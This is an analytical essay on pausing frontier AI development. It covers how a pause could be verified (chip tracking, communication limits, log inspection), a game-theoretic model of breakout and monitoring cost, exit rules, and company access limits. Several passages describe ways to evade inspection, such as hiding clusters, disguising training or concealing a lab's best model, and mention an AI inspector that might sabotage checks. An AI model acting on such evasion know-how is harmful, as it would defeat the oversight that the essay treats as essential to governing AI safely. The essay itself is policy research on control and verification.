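Sceptics such as Marcus, who think faster coding will not supply new ideas, could ask Anthropic to repeat its study comparing the next steps proposed by models and researchers, this time using randomly chosen moments and outside judges. If the models still did better, it would be hard to argue that AI lacks the judgement research needs. If each new model did much worse than the researchers, people who expect full self-improvement soon should become less confident.

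OpenAI's capability scores are a good test of nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models, so a second acceleration in its scores would need another cause, and AI research would be the obvious candidate. No second acceleration has appeared so far, which is some evidence for the explanation. It would also be reassuring if OpenAI's loss returned to its old slow decline, or if researchers kept reporting larger speed-ups while their models improved no faster. The second pattern would suggest that compute had become the bottleneck.

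The most useful evidence about the danger would come from tracking the same faults through several generations of models. If outside evaluators, using tests that the models could not recognise as tests, found that the faults became rarer as AI did more of the research, the fear that faults compound would look exaggerated. If the same fault became more common and less obvious, people who now want only the option of a pause would have a strong reason to use it. A few good years would probably not reassure Scher and colleagues, who think a warning could come too late.

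The labs already have some of this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training methods are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has published its loss record, and Anthropic published its own in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it redacted. If legislators read it in confidence, they could judge METR's conclusion without helping Anthropic's rivals catch up.

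## Whether a pause could be checked, and how long it would hold

Governments worried enough to agree on a pause would still want proof that the other side was keeping to it. Inspectors would have to find out how much compute each party has, what its chips are running, and whether anyone is continuing the research in secret. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) work out how the United States and China might check these things. They assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to fool inspectors, so some methods they consider weak would probably be good enough against a company.

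They think inspectors could start work within a year, but most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development. Access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read a lab's code doesn't need to infer what it is doing from sensor readings.

### Counting the chips

The simplest method is for each country to declare its data centres and let foreign inspectors count the chips, check them against a register and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) still judged that this could begin almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also calls inspections "currently deployable", but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, which is why the cameras matter.

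New chips are fairly easy to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. As far as Scher and Thiergart knew in 2024, nobody had a central record of them.

Inspectors who visit declared sites will miss undeclared ones. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. A government could hide 20 such clusters and link them for one large training run, and could afford to do so even if it cost 30% more than using a single site. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend following chips from the factory instead of relying on satellites and electricity records to find secret buildings.

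Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far the chip is from each one. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make another computer impersonate the chip.

Governments could practise some of this verification now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on chips that the United States has sold abroad. One is a video tour in which an auditor directs the camera. Another is to demand that the buyer send back certain chips at short notice, which a buyer who had smuggled them to somebody else would struggle to do.

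### Seeing what the chips are doing

If a pause lets labs keep serving existing models, inspectors have to tell running a model from training one. Both use the same basic arithmetic, but chips tend to work harder in training, perhaps at 40% of capacity compared with 20% when running a model. But a lab could disguise training by doing it at half speed, and the run would only take twice as long.

Scher and Thiergart think limiting how chips communicate is more promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the huge updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would not need access to the lab's code. But the limit would hinder permitted work with images and video, and it would stop working if researchers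 found ways to train with much less communication.

Inspectors could also check a lab's records by repeating parts of its training. The lab would save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings it used. Inspectors would rerun a few stretches in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results matched the saved copies. Building that data centre is the hard part, because each side would suspect the other of tampering with the chips.

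*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem of trust by monitoring the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world, which all traffic entering or leaving the cluster must cross.

Whatever method they use, inspectors have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. If they can explain 99% of what a data centre with 100,000 H100s has done, the remaining 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips working full time. Those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in about 12 days.

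| Method | Time to develop, as estimated in 2024 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips | Under a year | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are doing |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Chips without the feature, or with stolen keys |
| Limits on communication between groups of chips | Under a year | Research done by running existing models |
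| Repeating samples of recorded work | 1 to 5 years | Work on chips outside the records |
| Secure processors attached to chips | 2 to 5 years | Chips that nobody has fitted with one |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Under a year | Projects with few staff, or very loyal ones |

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor was designed to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, along with rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

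A large secret project is hard to keep quiet. As an invented example, if each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is over 99% with 500 people, but only 18% with 20. If AI agents do most of the work, far fewer people need to know about the project, so it is less likely to be reported.

### Why self-improvement is harder to check

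Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. If the model can do AI research, that research can continue on each small cluster. Limits on communication between groups of chips would not prevent this, because they are designed to let people keep running models.

AI research can also be done on a small scale. Barnett had earlier found that researchers developed about half of the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would need more computing power to test its ideas properly, which would make it easier to detect.

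Better algorithms also make the chip count less useful over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. To give the same protection a year later, inspectors would have to monitor anything with more than about five chips at the lower rate, or a quarter of a chip at the higher one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute at which a policy stops working.

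This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as large training runs. It is also meant to take effect before any lab has a model that can automate research. Barnett warns that the owner of such a model may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A lab's own use of a model looks like ordinary use from the outside. Scher and Thiergart expect a chip's power draw and network traffic to look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. The same is presumably true whether Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, is fixing a customer's website or designing its own successor, so someone would have to read what Heron was asked to do to tell the difference.

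Checking a waiting period would also require a lab's logs. A fingerprint of the weights can prove which model the lab is running, but not whether staff are testing its safety or using it to improve the next model.

### Reading the logs without taking the secrets

A lab's logs contain its most valuable ideas, and governments may come to treat those ideas as military secrets. Scher suggests having an AI system read the code, experiment logs and research documents, then report only possible violations to inspectors. For example, it might report that a program contains a new training method without revealing how the method works.

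Inspectors would have to be sure that the system sees everything, that nobody can trick it, and that it isn't sabotaging the inspection. None of this is easy in late 2026. Anthropic's automated code reviewer missed about two thirds of the bugs in the company's own test, though nobody had tried to hide them.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes inspections even though inspectors would see the labs' secrets. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs, where they could read, but not change, the labs' messages, code and compute records. They would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether these were research on more capable models. They could also limit how long AI agents may work without supervision, and monitor how much compute a lab uses to run models for its own staff. The labs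 already collect most of the necessary records.

AI Frontiers argues that this would give away little, because staff move between labs and spies can probably steal most secrets already. That is partly right, but stealing secrets takes time and sometimes fails, whereas an inspector could read all of them in an afternoon. If the pause then collapsed, a country that had been ahead would have helped its rival catch up. Inspectors would also see only the labs they knew about. AI Frontiers proposes finding the others through chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, but the last two would probably miss a cluster of 5,000 chips.

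Scher and Thiergart suggest a compromise in which inspectors live on site and have little contact with their home country for a time. If AI is advancing quickly, what they learned may be out of date within months or a couple of years. But a pause would stop that progress, so any secrets they learned would stay valuable for longer.

A pause is much easier to check within one country. Evaluators such as METR do not build competing models, so a lab can show them confidential data. They could check a waiting period today if they had legal access to the logs. The United States and China have no evaluator that both would trust, so for now a pause between them would require each to reveal a good deal to the other.

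Some sites may stay closed to inspectors whatever the method. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in weapons, and military data centres raise a similar problem. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing, but the country would lose the chips' economic benefits.

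### What nuclear inspections can teach

AI Frontiers points out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases for more than two decades. It argues that if rivals could do that, they can check the work logs of AI companies.

This comparison works well for chips because they are physical objects, a few factories make nearly all of the best ones, and two countries matter far more than the rest. Intrusive monitoring also has precedents. The START treaty of 1991 provided for continuous monitoring at some sites, and the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Some lab heads now propose a similar arrangement for AI companies.

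The methods used to verify nuclear arms limits work badly for models and ideas. Models, unlike warheads, can be copied onto a portable drive. Inspectors who read a lab's logs would learn exactly how it builds its models, whereas counting warheads reveals little about how to build one. And unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold every year.

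An undetected violation could also matter more under an AI pause than under a nuclear arms treaty. When each side has thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones hardly change the balance of power, but a single hidden project that automated AI research might change it a great deal. Inspectors would therefore have to be much more thorough.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison for AI research, because a small laboratory can do the work and much of the same science is useful in medicine. The record there is worse, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted that his country had violated it. The treaty on chemical weapons lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but none has ever done so, which suggests that governments may find such powers too confrontational to use.

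Most of the AI verification research cited here comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt and so has a reason to present one as workable. Their admissions about what inspectors would miss are therefore more persuasive than their optimism that a halt could work.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Nuclear negotiators wanted inspectors to find any serious violation in time for a response, but did not expect them to catch every violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this idea to AI. Gan asks how much time a country would have to respond to a breakout, in which its rival secretly resumes development, and how that time changes during a pause.

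Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's ideas from publications, leaks and so on. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up as the follower gets closer, so the follower slows down. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

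months, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how many times as much progress the follower was getting from diffusion as from its own research when the leader stopped. If diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month and u is 3.9, T is about 12 months. A follower with these values that had been keeping pace would have been only about 6 months behind, so the leader can stop for twice as long as its lead before the follower draws level.

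If both countries pause, neither trains better models, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause could therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that started on the first day, and would catch up sooner. In the full model, where research also speeds up as the follower's models improve, catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over a two-year pause.

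| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Violations that monitoring must be able to find per month, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from the same reasoning as the two labs' choice between racing and slowing down. Gan gives each country a score of 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for pausing together and 1 for an open race. By the earlier formula, a country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. If monitoring finds a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when m × w is about 0.383, so the detection rate has to be higher when there is less time to catch a violation.

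Gan assumes that better monitoring costs more, at 27 × m for each country. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The time available to catch a cheat must then be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months. From then on, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from the pause, so they would not agree to continue it.

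Other assumptions give very different dates.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart after finding a violation | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
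| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Cheaper monitoring helps a great deal, which is a good argument for funding monitoring technology before anyone needs it. In that example, the pause can hold until month 31.8 because Gan assumes it will last 36 months in all. After that, a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled end.

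A short pause therefore needs much less checking. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the pause lasts 6, the follower cannot overtake the leader even if it cheats undetected from the first day, though the leader would lose part of its lead. A five-year pause, which the AI Futures Project has proposed, would depend heavily on the factors in the table.

In the model, catch-up time falls because compute grows, so it would stay at 12 months if the agreement also stopped countries from installing more AI chips. Gan does not test this remedy. Stopping installation would be expensive for chipmakers and for everyone who wants to use existing models more. It also wouldn't help against secret improvements in algorithms, which need little compute.

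The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast, because Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took the 6-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to catch the leader cheating. If growing compute also helps a cheating leader, and 12 months of secret progress at full speed would be decisive, the pause can hold only until month 12.4.

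It is also unclear how much a breakout would achieve. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Overtaking is therefore decisive only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead, for example to launch a cyberattack.

Monitoring good enough to deter a rational government would still often miss a breakout. If the chance of catching one is 32%, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that success rate below 10% at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to find violations about 3.5 times as fast as the countries in the example are willing to pay for. People who think a single breakout could be catastrophic should want much better checks than Gan's test requires.

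Fear of a race can also undermine the agreement. In Gan's scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that believed this would keep waiting rather than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to resume would not be credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat credible. Given these risks, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

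The exact dates could easily be wrong, but the reason for the decline is fairly robust. As long as compute keeps growing, each month of a pause makes a later breakout faster, so inspectors who are good enough in the first year may not be good enough in the third.

### How a pause could end

Governments will be reluctant to enter a pause if they can't see a way out of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed the exit rules of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mostly deal with time limits, or with a country that wants to leave early.

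A pause could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Ending it when a council of experts judges that the danger has fallen far enough fits the purpose better, but governments may disagree with the experts and resent having handed them the decision. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that ending the pause was safe, because it would show only that the permitted models were safe. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an accident on purpose.

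Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

This is more practical than trying to settle the conditions before anyone signs, but it gives a country that wants to resume a reason to block every proposal and wait. If Gan's example is roughly right, the pause would need cheap monitoring or a limit on new chips to last five years.

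Countries could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members would have time to respond. The draft treaty's stricter exit terms would protect the remaining members better but might put some governments off joining.

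Neither rule could force a powerful country to stay in a treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many countries do not recognise its withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, before the treaty expired.

A pause could be most dangerous when it ends. If compute kept doubling every six months, labs would have 16 times as much after two years and, on Gan's assumptions, could advance four times as fast as when they stopped. After five years, they would have about 1,000 times as much and could advance 32 times as fast. The real increase would probably be smaller, because investors would buy fewer chips if labs couldn't use them for training. But labs would also have years of untested ideas, and Finke warns that developers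 who expect an agreement to lapse will spend its last months preparing to speed up.

Such a burst could undo much of the pause's benefit. In Gan's scenario, if the danger ends once the first country reaches the most advanced level, a two-year joint pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

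Finke therefore expects governments to raise the limit in steps. A lab with 16 times its old compute might at first use only a sixteenth of it for training, then double that share every three months, which would spread the increase over a year. Each country would need to be sure its rivals were taking the same steps, so the inspectors would have to stay after the pause ended.

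## Whether company limits can stand in for a pause

Relying on company limits is appealing because a lab can change its own rules within a day, while governments would need years to build most of those checks. The table compares an international pause with the two kinds of limit that labs already impose.

| | International pause | A lab's limits on itself | Access tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step it limits | Training and internal use | Training, internal use or both | Outside use, and sometimes release |
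| Whom it binds | Every lab in the countries that join | One lab | Outside users, but not the lab's own staff |
| Who can check it | Foreign inspectors, if governments admit them | The lab, and any evaluators it lets in | The lab, from its own records |
| How long it lasts | Until an agreed date or condition | As long as the lab chooses, such as 14 days or six weeks | Until the lab changes its rules, or users can get the same ability elsewhere |
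| Who can lift it | The governments together, though any of them could leave | The lab | The lab, sometimes with its government |

Access tiers can't directly replace a pause, because self-improvement happens at steps they don't restrict. A lab's limits on itself do restrict those steps, but they bind only that lab, which can drop them. Both kinds of limit could still slow self-improvement indirectly, depending on what other developers do.

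### Keeping the best model from careless developers

The indirect argument for tiers is that they keep strong research tools from people who would use them recklessly. This was part of Anthropic's reason for limiting Fable 5's help with frontier AI development. The company wrote that the limit avoids speeding up "the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service (quoted in Willison, 2026). Developers who break those terms may well be careless about safety too, though the quoted passage contains no evidence of this.

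How much the limit achieves depends on what a careless developer can use instead. Suppose the developer's research would take 12 months without AI and 6 months with the leader's best model, which doubles its speed. With an older model that makes research 1.6 times as fast, the work would take 7.5 months, so denying the developer the best model would delay it by a month and a half. But if it can download an open-weight model that makes research 1.9 times as fast, the delay is only about ten days.

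The leader, meanwhile, loses nothing. With these numbers, it does 24 months' worth of unaided research in a year while a rival with the older model does about 19, so the gap between them grows by nearly five months' worth of work.

The gap could grow much faster if AI research accelerates. *Model access for third parties* argues that people outside the labs who work on AI safety will need the labs' best models. It predicts that public models will lag 3 to 6 months behind internal ones, and suggests that the insiders' advantage in research speed might grow from 2 times to 60 times. The 60-times figure depends on a forecast of explosive progress, so it could easily be far too high. Still, a lag of a few months matters more when models improve faster, and safety researchers and auditors would also fall behind when they had the most to check.

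Some people think a larger lead would be good, as long as a careful lab has it. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) argues that labs need a lead and some market power to take costly precautions, such as more monitoring, or delays when a situation looks risky. Decker thinks that if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

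This is reasonable if the leader spends its lead on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that anyone should count on that. "SURA" is short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that a lab's staff should stop building dangerous AI even if nobody else does. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against this view. Buterin attacks a fallback plan that he attributes to Alexander, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible and then use the time to make it safe. He thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate, since both plans start from the belief that "we are the good guys".

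In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. So even a prominent critic of stopping alone prefers either kind of joint pause to racing for a lead.

Commercial pressure makes a lab less likely to use its lead for safety. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead may be better off keeping its best models for itself and building products that competitors can't. A lab could do this for profit while claiming to be cautious. Outsiders can get some idea of the motive from whether the lab also slows its own research. The safety argument is believable if it does, but otherwise the restrictions have mostly protected its business.

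### Howard's reverse rule

Jeremy Howard's test of sincerity would reverse the arrangement by letting everyone except the leading lab use that lab's best model for frontier research. He says the frontier would then "by definition" not advance.

An example with three labs shows how long the frontier would stop advancing. Lab A starts with a capability score of 100, lab B with 95 and lab C with 89. A lab that does frontier research with the best available model gains 2 points a month. At the end of each month, the lab with the highest score must stop all frontier research for the next month. This rule is stricter than Howard's proposal.

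| Month | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Who sits out next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 89 | A |
| 1 | 100 | 97 | 91 | A |
| 2 | 100 | 99 | 93 | A |
| 3 | 100 | 101 | 95 | B |
| 4 | 102 | 101 | 97 | A |
| 5 | 102 | 103 | 99 | B |
| 6 | 104 | 103 | 101 | A |
| 7 | 104 | 105 | 103 | B |
| 8 | 106 | 105 | 105 | A |

The frontier stays at 100 until B overtakes A in the third month. After that, A and B take turns overtaking each other, and the frontier rises by a point a month. Without the rule, A would have reached 116 by month 8. So the rule slows the frontier by more than half over the eight months, far more than any limit a lab has adopted, but doesn't stop it.

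The effect would weaken as more labs caught up. If n labs are level at the frontier, each of them sits out about one month in n, so the frontier advances at

(n − 1) / n

of its normal speed. That is half speed with two labs, two thirds with three, and 90% with ten. Giving everyone the best model would help more labs reach the frontier, so the rule would undermine itself over time.

The slowdown also depends on the new leader accepting the rule. If B has promised nothing, it keeps advancing after overtaking A and reaches 111 by month 8. A's restraint would then have delayed the frontier by two and a half months and given the lead to a lab with no limits.

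Howard's wording is weaker than the rule in the table, because it would bar the leader only from using its best model. A could continue its research with its second-best model. If that let it gain 1.5 points a month, A would be at 112 after eight months and still in front. The frontier would have advanced from the first day without any follower catching up, so Howard's claim is wrong even on its own terms.

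A lab could also get around the rule by hiding its best model, because rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. A lab with a secret model that scores 110 could publish one that scores 99, stay out of first place, and keep using the stronger one for research. Catching this would require inspecting the lab's internal models and logs, which is one of the hardest parts of checking compliance with a pause.

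The rule would do better at Howard's other aim, avoiding a dangerous imbalance of power. In the table, it shrinks the gap between the first lab and the last from 11 points to 1. Whether that is good depends on who is right in the earlier disagreement about leads. Decker would worry that no lab then had enough of a lead to be careful, while someone who distrusts all the labs would be glad that none was far ahead.

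Letting "everyone else" use the best model would be dangerous if that included people who want to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A frontier model without safeguards could presumably do more.

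Howard had objected to restricting access well before this dispute. In 2023 he argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. On this argument, the only way to be sure people can't misuse an AI model is to stop them from using it directly and let them reach it only through a narrow service its owner controls. A guarantee would require this, but imperfect safeguards can still be worthwhile, such as a classifier that reduces attacks by stopping most attackers.

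The rule doesn't require access without safeguards. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for hacking, biology and AI development, so it could remove the limit on AI development and keep the other two. Rival labs could then use Fable for research, while criminals would still face the safeguards. Some danger would remain, because a rival could use Fable to help build its own strong model and release it without safeguards.

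### How rivals wear away one lab's restraint

If a lab stops completely and a rival three months behind continues at the pace the leader had been keeping, the frontier does not advance for three months, then starts advancing again. However long the first lab stops, it delays the frontier only by the length of its lead. The delay could be somewhat longer if the rival had depended on the leader's ideas. In Gan's model of a pause, such a follower takes about twice the length of the lead to catch up.

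Since American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, a single lab could probably delay the frontier by a few months at most. Häggström still thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. For someone who expects the race to end in extinction, a few more months of life for everyone is a large benefit. But so short a delay would not provide the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei hopes for.

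Not all of Anthropic's rivals have slowed down with it. The day before Amodei announced the delayed training run, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic's limits had no effect on Google's research.

Open-weight models are further behind, but nobody can withdraw them once they are released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a public proprietary model first reached its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open-weight model had passed it by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

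Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months, using models released between January and May. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the private tests are more reliable, and Raschka's figures may understate how far behind open-weight models are.

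All these figures compare models that the public can use. If labs' internal models are another 3 to 6 months ahead, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be roughly 6 to 9 months behind the best existing models. This estimate is rough because it adds gaps measured in different ways.

So a lab's limits on access work only until someone else releases a comparable model without them, and the lab doesn't control when that happens. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with strict safeguards on hacking and biology. On 1 December anyone could download Amazon Ergo, whose overall score matches Fable 5's. Ergo may be worse at hacking and biology, since models with the same overall score can differ widely in particular abilities. But a lab that withholds an ability should expect to gain only months, and should have a plan for using them, as Anthropic did when it gave software companies a head start on fixing flaws.

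Labs can try to slow their followers by preventing distillation. They strengthened their defences against it in the summer and autumn of 2026, and for about two months Chinese labs released little that attracted attention. Then one of them released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 in independent tests by Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

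The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) treats this as a counterexample to the claim that China's models depend entirely on distillation. The counterexample is fair, but distillation could still matter. Moonshot might have closed the gap sooner with it, and may have gathered some of its data before the defences improved.

Governments could restrict open-weight models, but much of the industry opposes this. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter supporting open weights, signed by 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argue that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them would create "single points of failure". They also defend distillation as a widely used technique. Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight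 models, but it does want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

OpenAI signed the letter later and also endorsed the employees' request for ways to pace AI. The two positions are compatible as long as open-weight models stay well behind the frontier. If open-weight models catch up, a lab that agrees to slow down would have to worry about everyone who has downloaded one.

### What company limits could add to a pause

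A pause on training would make access tiers more important, because the strongest existing models would stay in use for longer. In late 2026 a lab replaces its best model every few months, but a two-year pause would give attackers two years to look for ways around the same model's safeguards. Labs would need to keep improving their classifiers, as Anthropic did when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's. The agreement would have to exempt classifier training from the pause.

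Tiers could also help to enforce a pause. An agreement that bars labs from using existing models to design better ones would also have to bind the labs' customers. Anthropic already uses a classifier to look for requests for this kind of work. If they make up 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated in June, 10 million requests a day would include 3,000 that a team of inspectors could examine with some help from software.

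The same classifier could monitor the lab's own staff during a waiting period. It would need to cover many more tasks than the current narrow limit does, and inspectors would have to confirm that the lab had not switched it off. Vetting users would also help, because the lab could then tell inspectors which organisation sent a suspicious request. The main obstacle is again open-weight models, because developers get no records when people run them on their own computers.

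Restricting what rivals can learn from a model may also make its developer more willing to slow down. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that by November harder distillation had already caused Chinese labs to fall further behind, so Anthropic and OpenAI worried less about them catching up and felt able to be more careful. The success of Kimi K3.1 Pro counts against this, and nobody at either company is on record as giving that reason. But the reasoning is sound, because a lab with a six-month lead can survive a delay that would put a lab with a six-week lead out of business.

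One lab's pause could grow into a joint one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier lab stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. The lab would define the pause to fit its own teams, so it could start without waiting for an international definition, then adapt the terms as other companies and governments joined.

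A lab that pauses first loses less if the pause is short. A lab with a three-month lead that stopped for one month and got no response would still be about two months ahead. It would also have learned something about its rivals that it could not have learned from public statements.

Irving prefers this to asking labs to promise that they will stop if others do. To keep that promise, labs would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies tend not to do. His own proposal doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because after a month the lab would have to decide whether a rival that had announced a "delay" had really joined the pause. Embedded evaluators would make that decision easier if both companies had them.

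### Whether voluntary limits weaken binding ones

A government that doesn't want to regulate AI can point to a lab's voluntary limits and say the industry is dealing with the problem. The public may relax, and legislators who do act may treat what the leading lab has done as the most they can reasonably demand. If so, a weak limit could do harm by making a strong one less likely.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much stronger the binding limit would be. Imagine that a voluntary wait delays dangerous AI by one month, while a law would delay it by four months and make the voluntary wait redundant. These figures are close to Lifland's estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait and for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. If the law has a 50% chance of passing without the voluntary wait, the average delay is two months. With the voluntary wait, the average is still two months if the law's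 chance falls to a third:

4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2

The voluntary wait is worth having unless it lowers the law's chance of passing from 50% to below about 33%. It would be surprising if one company's two-week wait had such a large political effect.

The calculation changes for someone who hopes for a five-year halt. A 10% chance of such a halt gives an average delay of six months. A voluntary wait that adds one month in the other cases shortens the average delay if it lowers the halt's chance from 10% to below about 8.5%, which a small loss of political pressure could do. This helps explain why people who want a long halt often oppose small voluntary steps that people with more modest aims welcome.

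There is little direct evidence that voluntary AI limits have displaced laws, but clearer evidence that they can be fragile. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, because its rivals might not stop. Such a promise is most likely to fail when competition is fiercest, which is also when a pause would be most useful.

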